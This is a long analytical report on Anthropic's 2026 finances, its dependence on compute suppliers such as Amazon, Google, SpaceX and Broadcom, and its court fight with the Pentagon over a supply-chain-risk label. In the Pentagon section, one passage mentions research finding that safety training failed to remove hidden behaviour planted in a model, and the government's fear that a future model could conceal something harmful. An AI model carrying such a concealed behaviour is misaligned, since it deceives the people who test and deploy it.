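Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would cover payments at that rate for around 20 months even without any revenue. According to the same paper, compute and infrastructure cost twice as much as Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later they cost 55% of revenue.

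The danger is in the later years. If demand for its models fell then, Anthropic would still owe the minimums and would have to negotiate with its suppliers when it had least to offer.

### How suppliers can influence Anthropic without votes

After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before the underwriters' extra shares slightly diluted them. Agreements that set limits of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google help stop either from becoming a controlling owner. Amazon's limit can't be a simple ceiling on its share of the whole company, since it already holds more than 12%. The limits don't restrict the influence that suppliers get from their contracts.

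Google's financing is the clearest example. By Rijo's account, Google could tie $30 billion of its promised investment to revenue targets, which reward a quick release. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version of the contract, so outsiders can't judge how hard they are to meet. At the time of the listing, Google still had $20 billion to provide, subject to conditions, and it used $10 billion of that to buy shares outright. The remaining $10 billion is less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised, so missing a target would now hurt much less than it would have a year ago.

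Other partners tie their investments to the amount of computing capacity. Chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and it paid half at the listing. Amazon's investment also depends partly on capacity. These conditions don't concern the mission directly, but they make it more expensive for Anthropic to stop using a partner's chips.

Broadcom supplies chips to Anthropic, lends it the rent for them, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Under an agreement from March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent, so Anthropic never receives cash from the notes. They carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, but notes that Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On $10 billion of notes, a year's interest would be about $930 million at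 the lower rate and $1.36 billion at the higher one. Anthropic could afford the extra $430 million, but a company that borrows its rent is probably already short of cash, and the higher rate would apply when it had also broken its agreement with the lender.

The suppliers' stakes in Anthropic may also restrain them. At the end of September Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. If a dispute with Amazon cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, Amazon would lose nearly $48 billion on paper, or more than four years of Anthropic's minimum payments. This makes a sudden withdrawal by Amazon unlikely, but Amazon could still ask for smaller things, such as better prices or earlier access to models.

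The suppliers' own models complicate this. If Anthropic ran short of compute, Google would gain customers for its Gemini models but lose money as a shareholder. Both effects could be large, and it isn't clear which would be larger. Zinner cautions that having these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### What would happen if SpaceX left?

SpaceX could leave sooner than Anthropic's other compute suppliers. Anthropic has two agreements with it, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore lose the first block of capacity by early April and the second by the end of May. SpaceX could give notice without a breach of contract, whether because of a disagreement over safety, a better offer from another customer, or its own need for chips, since it competes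 with Anthropic through the former xAI business.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion in revenue that quarter from a customer it called "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If the two figures describe the same purchases, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure spending and was its largest supplier for the quarter, ahead of Google and Amazon.

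SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power must be smaller than its share of the spending, because Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more. If SpaceX's compute cost 50% more per unit, the $5.0 billion bought what $3.3 billion would have bought elsewhere, or about 41% of Anthropic's capacity. If it cost twice as much, the share was about 34%.

If Anthropic lost that capacity for one quarter and couldn't replace it, it would have to cut research, customer service or both. If it cut them equally and revenue fell in proportion, it would lose $5.8 billion to $6.9 billion of the third quarter's $17.0 billion. It would also save the $5.0 billion it had been paying SpaceX, so the direct cost would be roughly $1 billion to $2 billion, which it could easily pay after the listing. The lasting damage would come from customers leaving because the service was slow, or from research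 falling behind if managers protected customers first. The loss could also be greater by 2027. At full delivery the SpaceX agreements would cost $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter.

SpaceX would also lose a lot from a separation. Customer B accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, and few other companies could rent so much compute at once. In the bargaining model, large losses on both sides largely offset each other, so neither side has much power to demand a concession.

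But SpaceX might lose less than its accounts suggest. On October 25 Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely stopped lending to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. If he is right, fewer new data centres will open, and the ones already running will be worth more. SpaceX could then find other tenants more easily or use the chips for its own models. SpaceX also bought no stock in Anthropic's private sale, so it lacks Amazon's and Google's reason for restraint.

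Cape Fear Advisors expects that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, because its compute is expensive and its contract is the easiest to end. Anthropic has said that it wants to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but the new capacity may not arrive in time. Anthropic's firmer long-term contracts should cost about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, so a lot of capacity is on its way. However, it has to arrive by the spring to cover a SpaceX exit, and Anthropic will need much of it for its own growth. Replacing SpaceX would probably take six months to a year, longer than the 90 days Anthropic would get.

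The trust could do very little in such a dispute. Its directors could accept SpaceX's terms or give up the capacity, but they couldn't make SpaceX stay. Their best protection would be to have paid for spare capacity elsewhere well before the dispute.

### Several chips, several clouds and Anthropic Direct

Using several suppliers reduces Anthropic's dependence on any one of them. Google accounts for about 13% of the $900.9 billion total, Amazon for about 12% and Microsoft for about 5%. Broadcom accounts for about 18% if its share has not changed since the October draft. By comparison, Azure would account for about 38% of OpenAI's commitments up to 2030. Losing any one supplier would not remove most of Anthropic's future compute, and its software already runs on chips from several designers.

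The suppliers are less independent than they appear in this list. Broadcom leases Anthropic TPUs, which Google designed and Broadcom helps to make, so the Broadcom lease and Google's cloud contract, together about 31% of the total, both rely on Google's chip designs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the most advanced chips for Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, so an interruption there would affect nearly every supplier at once. TSMC and the memory maker Micron also bought Anthropic stock in November.

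Anthropic Direct, the company's name for the chips it leases in dedicated facilities, goes further. Anthropic secures data centre space early and chooses the chips later, when it knows more about what it will need. This gives it leverage because it can let chip makers compete for a building it already controls, and it can run the site without relying on a cloud company's staff and priorities. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Anthropic gains control over some decisions that a cloud contract leaves to the cloud company, such as which workloads run first.

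But Anthropic leases these sites and chips, so it trades some dependence on clouds for dependence on landlords and lenders. Some of these landlords are small companies that must borrow to build. Some of the $213.8 billion of commitments with conditions or termination rights could fall through if a supplier can't get financing, facilities or permits. Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda includes $34.9 billion that ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on a facility. Nscale, another cloud company, only has to make its best efforts to raise the money it needs. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027.

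These smaller suppliers have little power to make demands. Anthropic's yearly payments to Nscale would be about 23 times Nscale's current revenue, so Nscale would be unlikely to threaten to leave. But it might fail to build its data centres. A laboratory can lose as much compute when a supplier goes bankrupt as when one turns hostile. If several suppliers failed in the same credit squeeze, Anthropic would have to go back to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which can pay for data centres from their own profits. Anthropic Direct therefore protects best against a supplier that becomes difficult and worst against a general credit squeeze.

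Anthropic might replace a small cloud company within months and SpaceX within a year. Replacing Google would probably take several years, because the Broadcom lease also relies on Google's chips and no other company could quickly offer that much capacity. Replacing Amazon would take years too. Google is therefore the most likely to be Anthropic's dominant partner over the long term, even though SpaceX may have received more of Anthropic's money in the third quarter.

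### Has anything tested the trust yet?

Anthropic's trust has kept formal control so far. It held its four board seats through the largest share sale in history, and no supplier gained a vote in return for its money. But the listing is only weeks old, and the trust's majority dates from February. The founders gained the most, since they can now win any general vote. No public record shows the trust and the founders in open disagreement, so the trust's ability to resist them is untested.

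Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because of short-term compute and a charge for matching donations, but its share sales left it with enough cash to survive the loss of any one supplier for a while. The cash also protects the mission, because Anthropic could offer a supplier money instead of a concession.

The second test is much harder to apply. Anthropic and its suppliers usually agree, because both want Anthropic to buy more compute and sell more powerful models. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow frontier AI development only if the rest of the industry did the same, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research. A company with these beliefs has little reason to quarrel with a supplier over the pace of releases, so calm relations are weak evidence that the trust works.

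The closest thing to a real test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the pressure came from the government and the company's suppliers had to decide whether to stay.

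## Did Anthropic's cloud partners stay when the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all kept working with Anthropic after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in March 2026, but they stopped offering Claude for Pentagon work. The Pentagon applied the label after Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of Claude. All three cloud companies also sell to the military, so the Pentagon could pressure several of Anthropic's compute suppliers at once.

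### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude and has no technical means to enforce its terms.

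In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

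On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

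### What the government threatened and what it ordered

In a social media post on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither post cited any legal authority. Read literally, Hegseth's post would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between their military contracts and Anthropic, since renting out chips and reselling Claude are both commercial activities.

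The formal orders were much narrower. They relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls Anthropic the first American company to receive such a designation. One law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" could sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence, military command or weapons.

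| Measure | What it covered | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | The California court ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's post | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | The California court ruled against it in August |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic's role as contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | The California court ruled against it in August |
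| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | The appeals court in Washington upheld it in September |

The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers interpreted the first designation narrowly in court, saying contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and even as a general tool to write software for a Pentagon system. But they would not agree to an injunction against Hegseth's broader ban, so for almost a month the cloud companies couldn't be sure that the narrow interpretation applied.

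### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft did

Microsoft responded first, saying on March 5 that its lawyers had concluded Claude could stay in its products for every customer except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon took the same position the next day, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Amazon added that it would help Pentagon customers move to "alternatives running on AWS", its cloud service. Amazon would probably lose little revenue, because the replacement models would also run on its computers.

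Microsoft (2026) also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order, explaining that it had built Claude into products it sold to the military. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude, but the designation took effect immediately for contractors, who would have to check and rebuild their products at their own expense. Microsoft also wrote that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or be able to start a war on its own. The second principle is narrower than Anthropic's, since it wouldn't rule out autonomous weapons in a war that people had started.

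Microsoft avoided attacking the Pentagon, one of its major customers. It asked for a pause and a negotiated settlement, and noted that other companies had already agreed terms. One was OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a large shareholder. Microsoft could have gained if the Pentagon had replaced Claude with OpenAI's models, so its support for Anthropic is somewhat stronger evidence than support from a company with no stake in a competitor.

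None of the three cloud partners filed a brief under its own name in the Washington appeal, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Technology trade associations filed briefs, which let their members support Anthropic less visibly. GeekWire reported that 37 engineers and researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a separate brief.

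None of the three cloud companies is known to have withdrawn compute or investment from Anthropic. Google and Microsoft were among the suppliers that bought its stock in November, and SpaceX, another large military contractor, began renting chips to it after the dispute started. The cloud companies withdrew only distribution to the Pentagon, which the formal orders required.

### Did the Pentagon have a point?

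The Pentagon had some reason to worry about relying on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that it might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped that argument, because Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it, and argued instead that the company could hide something harmful in a future version. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said AI three months later would be "totally different", Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), so approving today's model would settle little.

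The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. But tests can miss things. Anthropic's own researchers reported in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour they had planted in a model. This concern applies to every AI company, however, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. That left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

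The Pentagon also objected to a private company having a say over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them for permission when it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander can hardly wait for a supplier's approval during a battle. In effect, the Pentagon feared being the dependent customer in a hold-up. That was a good reason to switch suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help with, but a poor reason to cut Anthropic off from companies that rent it computers for civilian work.

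### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9, because the two laws send challenges to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked both posts and the first designation on March 26, then ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that an open disagreement over contract terms gave no reason to expect sabotage. An email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, did particular damage to the government's case. In it, he wrote that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

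Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

The Washington court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second designation. It described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, compared with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. On September 25 Katsas and Rao upheld it, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, dissented.

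On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He notes that since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch.

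For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but it can't order contractors to end their other business with Anthropic. Some may do so without being legally required to. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

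### Why did the refusal hold?

Its leaders' convictions best explain why Anthropic refused. When Amodei turned the Pentagon down, he knew that Hegseth had threatened Anthropic's business with other companies too. Anthropic argued that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI.

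Financial self-interest could have led Anthropic either to hold out or to give in. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the company could easily give it up. But Anthropic estimated that the threatened measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and losing its cloud suppliers would have been worse still. Its leaders may have judged that such a broad ban was illegal and wouldn't last, or that giving in would lose them the trust of staff and customers. These motives are hard to separate from conviction.

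There is no good evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the board influenced the decision. Lin's 59-page order names Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, but doesn't mention any act by the trustees or directors. The order is about the government's conduct, so this omission is only weak evidence that they did nothing. The trustees may have had nothing to do because the chief executive was already defending the mission. The trust would have mattered more if Amodei had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms.

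Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation probably helped a little. The directors could have cited it if shareholders had sued over the lost revenue, but it didn't require them to refuse.

The partners' own interests and the speed of the California court best explain why Anthropic didn't suffer more. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Digital Today, and Microsoft had built Claude into its own products, so cutting Anthropic off would have hurt them too. Their lawyers also had a sound reading of the law that let them keep both Anthropic and the Pentagon as customers. Lin's injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's post, before any of them had to test that reading and risk losing the Pentagon's business.

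### What the dispute cost, and the three tests

Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's revenue still rose by almost half between the second quarter and the third. Lin gave such figures little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. The figures also don't show how Anthropic would have done under a full boycott.

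Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations but kept the two it considered essential. It also kept working with the government, briefing officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence, and committing resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. The Pentagon didn't get the terms it wanted, but Anthropic wasn't refusing to help the military in general.

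Anthropic passes all three tests, though not all were severe. Formal control survived, but nobody had tried to change who elects the directors. The business also survived, with help from the injunction. The mission result is the most impressive, because Anthropic kept its limits despite a threat to most of its business. It is better evidence than OpenAI's record in November 2023. However, the pressure came from a customer Anthropic could survive losing, and its suppliers took its side. The dispute doesn't show what Anthropic would do if Google or Amazon wanted the same concession.

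The episode shows a limit to buying from several suppliers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell to the American military, so a lawful version of Hegseth's ban could have applied to all four at once. The others could partly make up for the loss of one, but they could not have protected Anthropic from a government with power over all of them.

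## Which protections reduce a supplier's leverage, and what do they cost?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft stood by Anthropic in 2026 partly because it suited them. A laboratory also needs protections that work when supporting it doesn't suit a supplier. In the bargaining model, the laboratory's concession is half the difference between what it would lose by separating (L) and what the supplier would lose (S). A protection can lower L, raise S, or keep S from falling below zero by stopping the supplier from gaining staff and technology after a split. Other protections change neither L nor S and only limit what the laboratory can give away.

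| Protection | Laboratory's loss (L) | Supplier's loss (S) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several clouds and chip types | Falls | Little change | Engineering work and smaller discounts |
| Leased or owned data centres | Falls | Little change | Debt |
| Long notice from the supplier | Falls | Little change | A higher price |
| Guaranteed capacity | Falls while the contract lasts | Rises, because leaving means damages | Fixed payments |
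| Cap on a partner's stake | No change | Falls | Less capital |
| Limits on hiring and licences | Falls a little | Rises | Cheaper licences and legal risk |
| Mission body approves contracts | No change | No change | Slower deals |

### How hard is it to move a model between chips?

A trained model is a very large set of numbers that any suitable chip can calculate with, but the software that runs it is harder to move. Programs for Nvidia's chips generally rely on its CUDA tools, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have their own compilers. To switch chips, engineers have to rewrite the most heavily used routines, divide the model differently because chips differ in memory and connections, and check that the answers still match.

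Inference is easier than training to move to another supplier's chips. Small groups of chips answer requests independently, so a laboratory can send 1% of its traffic to the new chips, compare the results and then expand. In training, thousands of chips work on one calculation and exchange results at every step, so a slow connection or a small numerical error can delay the whole run. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

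Anthropic's move to Trainium gives a rough idea of how long such a move takes. Anthropic agreed in September 2023 to train future models on Amazon's chips, and Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 of them for Anthropic in October 2025. Much of those two years went into making chips and building data centres, so the software alone probably took less time.

Using several kinds of chips also creates continuing work. In September 2025 Anthropic explained three faults, two of them involving TPUs, that had made Claude's answers worse that summer. A misconfigured group of TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and an error in the TPU compiler sometimes discarded the most likely next word. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because the symptoms differed between platforms.

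The expense does bring some returns. Anthropic says it can match each workload to the chip that suits it best. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露芯片策略，分析师称可能动摇英伟达定价权* (2026), the chip analyst Patrick Moorhead argued that a customer able to move work among four platforms negotiates from a very different position. But he said switching remains difficult, especially for training, and only the largest laboratories can afford to prepare for it. A small mission-locked company may therefore have to rely on its contracts.

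Even a move between similar chips is expensive in an emergency. When Anthropic's contract with SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month, PitchBook (2026) estimated that leaving in a hurry would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering and slower service. The contract is now planned to cost $3.1 billion a month. If the cost of leaving grew in proportion, it would be about $7 billion to $12 billion.

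A laboratory also has to find available chips. A 2025 report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, describes waits of several months for AI chips at the major clouds in late 2023. One developer said at the time that access required an existing contract or payment in advance. A small standing contract with a second cloud can therefore be valuable beyond the capacity it provides, because it gives the laboratory a place in the queue for more chips.

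Chips designed around one laboratory can also make the supplier dependent. FTC staff noted that other developers might struggle to adapt their models to a supercomputer that Microsoft had built specifically for OpenAI. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Amazon was completing well over a gigawatt of data centres with Anthropic as the anchor customer. Amazon would have more trouble filling a cluster of its own Trainium chips than one of Nvidia's, which more companies know how to use. This raises S, but it also raises L, because Anthropic has to keep its software working on Trainium.

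### Leasing or owning the data centres

A laboratory can buy computing from a cloud company, lease chips in a building that serves nobody else, or own everything. Each step brings more control and more borrowing. Anthropic Direct uses the second option. Forlini reported that its rent totals $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year before interest.

Epoch AI explains how one such lease is financed. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors to buy racks of TPU chips, which Anthropic commits to lease for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt, and the racks serve as collateral if it stops paying. Broadcom's support for most of the financing lowered the interest rate.

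Lenders like these want their rent and don't sell a competing chatbot. As long as Anthropic pays on time, they have little reason to care whether it delays a model, and little power to do anything about it. If it misses payments, it could lose the chips. A lease therefore protects a company's mission much better when the company has plenty of cash than when it is running out.

Spreading sites across countries protects against local failures. Forkast reports that Anthropic has a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra for 133 megawatts of capacity in Norway. The Norwegian site would be little help in another dispute with Washington, because Anthropic is an American company and the site will use Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export controls.

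Full ownership costs far more. Stargate's plan to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts implies about $50 billion per gigawatt, and the owner would still need a chip supplier. Anthropic has started to design its own chips. 鲍's *Anthropic自研芯片落子* reports that the company hired Amir Salek, who founded Google's custom chip business and led the first seven generations of TPU. The project could eventually reduce Anthropic's reliance on Google's designs, but new chips usually take years to develop, and another company will have to manufacture them.

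### What a supply contract can secure

Notice periods reduce L. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to replace its supplier and loses 5 for every month without one. If the supplier can leave without notice, L is 60, and with S at 10 the concession is 25, as in the original example. Three months' notice cuts L to 45 and the concession to 17.5. Ten months' notice cuts L to 10, the same as S, so neither side has any leverage. The calculation assumes that the laboratory starts looking at once and that the supplier performs properly until the notice period ends.

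The best notice clause for the laboratory requires long notice from the supplier and short notice from the laboratory. Anthropic's SpaceX agreements require 90 days' notice from either side, which Anthropic may have accepted to get scarce chips quickly. Suppliers will usually charge for agreeing to give longer notice than their customer. In the example, three months' notice would be worth up to 7.5 to the laboratory.

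A capacity guarantee lowers L for as long as it lasts. It can also raise S, since a supplier that breaks it will owe damages. Reuters' long contract with LSEG had a similar effect. But the supplier has to be able to honor the guarantee, and some of Anthropic's smaller suppliers still have to find financing.

Mozilla's agreement with Yahoo shows how valuable an exit right can be after a supplier is sold. A laboratory could ask for the right to leave without penalty if a competitor buys its cloud company, or if the cloud company starts favouring its own models when chips are short. It could also ask for a clause barring the supplier from ending, slowing or repricing the service because the laboratory has delayed or withdrawn a model for safety reasons. The supplier could claim to have acted for another reason, so the clause would need to set damages in advance and put the burden of proof on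 the supplier.

### Caps on shares, hiring and licences

Limits on a supplier's votes stop it from helping to elect directors and have little downside for a laboratory. But the limits need to cover more than shares. FTC staff found that at least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. They also noted that Microsoft once had an observer on OpenAI's board, and that one person served on both companies' boards for more than three years. Consultation rights like these let a partner object before a decision is final, when it is easier to change.

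A cap on the supplier's share of the profits is harder to justify, because a large stake gives the supplier a reason not to exploit its leverage. Non-voting stock without a tight cap may be better if the stock stays non-voting and the supplier can't sell it just before a dispute.

Limits on hiring address the most dangerous case in the model, where the supplier gains 40 by hiring the laboratory's staff and the concession rises to 45. FTC staff listed three deals in which a startup's leader moved to a cloud company: Inflection's to Microsoft, Character.ai's to Google and Adept's to Amazon. They also found that partners may place engineers in each other's companies, so a supplier can learn in advance whom it would want to hire.

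A supplier's standalone promise not to hire the laboratory's staff may not hold up in court. American authorities treat standalone agreements between employers not to recruit each other's workers as serious antitrust violations, and in 2010 the Justice Department took action against Google, Apple and others over them. A narrow restriction is more likely to be upheld if a genuine partnership needs it, but it would still be unfair to employees, who would lose a possible employer because of a contract they never signed.

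Restricting the technology instead of the people may work better. A licence could end if the supplier hires more than, say, 10% of the laboratory's researchers within a year. Suppose the staff are worth 40 to the supplier with the licence but only 15 without it. S then rises from −30 to −5, and the concession falls from 45 to 32.5. However, a cloud company will pay less for a licence it could lose, and it may refuse to build products on it. A laboratory that badly needs money will find this protection hardest to get.

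### Should the mission body approve major supply contracts?

Giving a trust or foundation a veto over large supply contracts wouldn't change L or S. It would work like a lock in Schelling's argument, by preventing managers from making concessions that harm the mission. Trustees would also see the contract before it binds the company. Reuters' trustees already have a similar power, because Thomson Reuters needs their consent to reduce the news contract's annual fee.

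Trustees who approve every contract would become part of management. They would need experts on chips, power and finance, and a laboratory competing for scarce capacity could lose it while the trustees deliberated. A veto over the whole contract could also make them easier to pressure, because managers who have spent months negotiating can tell them that refusal means running out of compute.

A narrower veto would avoid some of this. Managers could agree prices and quantities on their own but would need the trustees' consent for any term that gives a partner exclusivity, access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), influence over releases, or money tied to a release date. Trustees would see every other large contract and have a fixed time, perhaps ten days, to ask questions. Even with a good veto, trustees can refuse a harmful contract but can't make a supplier offer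 a better one.

### The price of guaranteed compute

Take-or-pay commitments reduce a supplier's leverage, and they give the supplier less reason to push for an early release because it gets its money either way. But they also give the laboratory more reason to hurry, since it owes the same amount whether or not the new model is on sale.

Suppose a laboratory has yearly revenue of $50 billion, fixed compute payments of $40 billion, and $8 billion in salaries and other costs, leaving a $2 billion profit. If it delays a model for safety reasons and loses 25% of its revenue over a year, revenue falls to $37.5 billion, which is $2.5 billion less than its compute payments alone, and the profit becomes a $10.5 billion loss. The directors then have a strong financial reason to release the model, even though no supplier has threatened anything.

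One remedy is to make some of the payments flexible, so that they fall with revenue, but flexible compute usually costs more. The next table compares what is left after compute costs, before salaries and other expenses, if half the laboratory's compute is flexible.

| Contract | Normal year | Year of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| All payments fixed | $10 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| Half flexible, at the same price | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
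| Half flexible, at a 25% higher price | $5 billion | −$1.25 billion |

With the 25% premium, the laboratory gives up $5 billion in every normal year to save $1.25 billion in a year of delay. Unless delays were very common, it would do better to sign the fixed contract and put the difference in a reserve. A mission lock could require this reserve and let trustees control when managers may spend it. In the example, $10.5 billion would cover a full year's delay, including salaries.

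A right to sublet would also help. A laboratory with fewer customers needs less capacity for inference, and if it could sublet $4 billion of unused capacity at half price, it would recover $2 billion of the $2.5 billion shortfall. Suppliers will probably resist, since the laboratory would then compete with them for customers.

Anthropic is currently safer than this imaginary laboratory. Its compute and infrastructure cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so revenue could have fallen by about 42% and still covered them. But its commitments grow every year, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them.

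Customers could share the risk. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers businesses discounts for signing multi-year contracts with minimum payments, and that it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026. That is about 15% of what it owes in the year after September. Around 80% of its revenue in the first half still came from businesses that pay by usage.

Fixed contracts also carry a price risk. According to 凤凰网, the investor Ken Griffin compared AI chips to airlines because chips cost little to run once bought, so rental prices could collapse if there were too many. A laboratory with ten-year commitments would then keep paying the old price while new competitors rented for less. A glut would also make suppliers more dependent on their existing customers, which might let the laboratory renegotiate. Contracts that reset prices to the market every two or three years would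 reduce this risk, but the laboratory would pay more if market prices rose.

### What have competition authorities done?

The FTC's study, the most detailed official account of these partnerships, covered Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Staff found that the laboratories had to spend much of the cloud companies' investment on those companies' services. Staff warned that spending commitments, exclusive terms and technical barriers could make it hard to change supplier, and that the combined terms could turn laboratories into long-term customers. When the FTC published the report, its chair, Lina Khan, said such partnerships could "create lock-in".

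The FTC report was a study, so it imposed no remedies, and staff said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson supported publication but told readers to skip the section on future risks or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He had a fair point that three partnerships can't show how a whole industry will develop. But the report's warning about spending commitments has held up. In 2023, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. Its present commitment averages about $11 billion a year.

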